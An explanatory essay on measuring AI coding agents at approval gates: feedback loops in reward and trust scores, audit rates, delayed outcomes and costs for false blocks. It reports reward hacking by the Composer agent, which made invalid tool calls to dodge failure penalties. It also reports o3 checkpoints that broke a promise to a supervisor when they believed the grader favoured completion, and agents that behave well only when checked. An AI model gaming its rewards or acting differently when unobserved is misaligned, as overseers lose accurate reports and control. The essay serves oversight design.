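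Composer also learned to exploit two gaps in how its training counted results. One was that the developers originally discarded cases in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. The agent learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty for failing. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad results. A reliability record that leaves out blocked proposals has a similar gap.

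In the other case, the agent learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. An approver who rejects everything avoids blame in a similar way. The developers noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward. Otherwise, the amount of editing would have fallen steeply.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each attempt to exploit the reward becomes a bug report. That is true of failures that users or developers notice, as they did here. The argument is less reassuring about errors like those in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where people looked carefully and still approved the wrong answer. Nobody reports these errors at the time, and training continues to reward them.

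### Models that aim at the grader

A model that learns from rewards may come to aim less at doing the task than at satisfying its grader, the process that scores it. The two aims are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believed about its grader.

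Researchers made two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 saved during training. They trained one on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. They trained the other on documents describing a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. Both copies were then given a coding task and had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, although breaking the promise would let them finish. A model that ignores its grader's preferences should behave no worse when it believes the grader favours task completion.

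Late in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. Early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap also grew in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions followed the grader's preferences more on harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, though the trend was weak in some evaluations.

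These were intermediate versions without safety training, so the figures don't describe a released product, and the graders were automated. But if a developer rewards an agent for getting approvals, the approver becomes part of the grader, and the agent may learn to do what the approver will accept instead of what the organisation wants.

This possibility makes it riskier to remove a gate after a good record. The earlier calculation assumed that the agent would still make 40 bad proposals in 1,000 without the strict approver. An agent that behaves well because it expects a check might make more once the checks stop. Højmark and colleagues warn that such good behaviour may not last without oversight. An organisation should therefore test an agent under the conditions it will work in, including some without an approver, before relying on a record from the gate. It can do that safely in a sandbox,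 although the agent may recognise the test.

### Keeping the score independent of the checking

The surest way to stop a loop is to base the agent's score on something that checking doesn't change. In the equation, that makes *b* zero. The table shows the error rate that different records would give the same agent, which makes 40 bad proposals in 1,000:

| What counts as an agent error | Strict approver checks everything | Nobody checks |
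|---|---|---|
| Rejections | 5.6% | 0% |
| Executed harms | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Executed harms and blocked bad proposals | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| The same, if people notice only half the harms | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Proposals that an automated check flags before the decision | 3.7% | 3.7% |

In the last row, the automated check misses 17% of bad proposals and wrongly flags 0.4% of good ones, the same rates as Claude Code's. It would flag about 33 of the 40 bad proposals and four good ones. The resulting rate is slightly too low, but neither a tired approver nor a strict one can improve it. If the organisation also wants to measure the approver's own judgement, the approver shouldn't see the flag before deciding, although for dangerous actions, blocking the harm matters more than keeping that measurement clean.

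Scoring proposals before the decision deals well with both feedback loops that run through the agent's score. It works less well as a training reward, because the agent can learn to satisfy the automated check, as it can a person. Using separate checks for training and measurement would make this easier to spot. If the agent passed the training check more and more often while the measurement check found as many errors as before, the agent would be learning the training check's weaknesses.

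### Waiting for the outcome

A developer can also treat approval as provisional, delaying the reward until the consequences are clearer and withholding credit if the action proves harmful. This corrects the reward for approved errors that people eventually notice, but not for proposals that never ran. An organisation that relied only on outcomes would therefore still credit the agent with the strict approver's work.

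*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested delayed judgement with a shopping assistant. A simulated customer talked to the assistant, then chose a product or bought nothing. The researchers scored a purchase at −1 if it failed to meet the customer's requirement, and buying nothing at 0. When they trained the assistant on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose but the customers' average score fell below zero, which is worse than if they had bought nothing. In one case the assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did.

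The alternative was to show the evaluator a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the requirement, before asking for a rating. Satisfaction and actual results then rose together, and the average result became positive. The main experiments used a language model as the customer, but a study with human participants also found better results and greater satisfaction.

Liang and colleagues stress that the outcome must not depend on what the assistant told the customer. At an approval gate, a sandbox run could supply the outcome quickly, as long as the person or program judging it doesn't rely on the agent's explanation.

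Real outcomes take longer to appear, and how long to wait for them depends on the action. A broken test may show up within minutes, while a missing backup may not matter for months. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. But if people notice only half the harms, removing the gate lowers the recorded error rate from 3.8% to 2.0%. An organisation that relies on delayed outcomes therefore still needs to look for unreported failures.

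### An audit rate that trust cannot lower

Trust scores undermine the evidence they are based on when they also determine where it comes from. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) shows that the damage can be severe, using a simulation in which agents choose other agents to work with and rate them afterwards. The researchers measured how well the ratings identified agents that always gave wrong answers, using F1, a score that equals 1 when the system flags every bad agent and no good ones.

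Detection of bad agents was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured highly rated ones without excluding the rest. It fell to 0.07 when agents used only partners above a minimum rating, because the excluded agents got no more work and the system never gathered enough evidence to confirm that they were bad. Missing evidence causes a similar problem at an approval gate, where checking stops because a score is high.

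An organisation can therefore audit a trusted agent less often, but it shouldn't stop entirely. It should choose which proposals to audit at random, and nobody whose record depends on the results should control the minimum audit rate. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) applies a similar principle to an open-source trust system. Customers can make its default risk settings stricter but not looser, and a good score never lets an agent skip human approval for critical decisions. The paper's tests cover the software's speed and its detection of attacks, so they don't show how well such a minimum catches honest mistakes.

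The minimum audit rate has to be high enough that auditors are likely to find errors. If an organisation audits 2% of 1,000 proposals and 4% of all proposals are bad, the audit has a 44% chance of finding no errors. Auditing 10% cuts that chance to less than 2%. At $3 for each two-minute audit, the larger sample costs $300, compared with $8,000 in damage if nobody blocks the bad proposals. These figures assume that auditors recognise every bad proposal they see.

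Auditing a tenth of the proposals is useful mainly because it shows that the error rate is still about 4%, so the organisation can restore more checking. The audit itself prevents little harm, since it would stop only about four of the 40 bad actions even if the strict approver did it before they ran. The audits will change nothing if the organisation keeps using the approval rate as its score.

Old evidence also has to expire. Chard and colleagues' system halves the weight of a rating every three days, so ratings from before an update soon count for little. That is probably too fast for rare errors, which take thousands of proposals to measure. Halving the weight more slowly makes the score steadier but slower to reflect a worse version of the agent. Resetting the record whenever the agent changes, as in Hsu and colleagues' scheme for banks, avoids some of this conflict, because the organisation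 can then keep a long record for each version.

### A price for false blocks

None of these measures gives an approver a reason to accept useful proposals. If *p* is the chance that a proposal is bad, *L* the loss from a harmful action and *F* the cost of a false block, rejecting the proposal is worthwhile when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*).

With a $200 loss and a $10 false block, the threshold is about 4.8%. An approver who knows only that 4% of proposals are bad should accept each one, because accepting costs $8 on average and rejecting costs $9.60. If false blocks carry no charge, the threshold falls to zero, and the approver should reject every proposal that carries any risk.

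Charging too much for false blocks creates the opposite problem. If a false block counts as heavily as a harm, the threshold for blocking rises to 50%, and an approver protecting their record will accept a command that has a 40% chance of deleting customer data. A simple count of mistakes has this effect because it gives a wasted minute and a lost database the same weight. The charge should vary with the action, so that wrongly rejecting a doubtful deletion hurts an approver's record only a little, and less than wrongly rejecting a routine test run.

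The organisation also has to find out which blocks were false. It can do this by auditing rejected proposals, but only if the auditors judge what the approver could have known. An approver who rejects an unexplained script that turns out to be harmless may have made the right decision. Charging that false block to the approver would teach them to accept the next unexplained script, while charging it to the agent would give its developer a reason to show what the script does.
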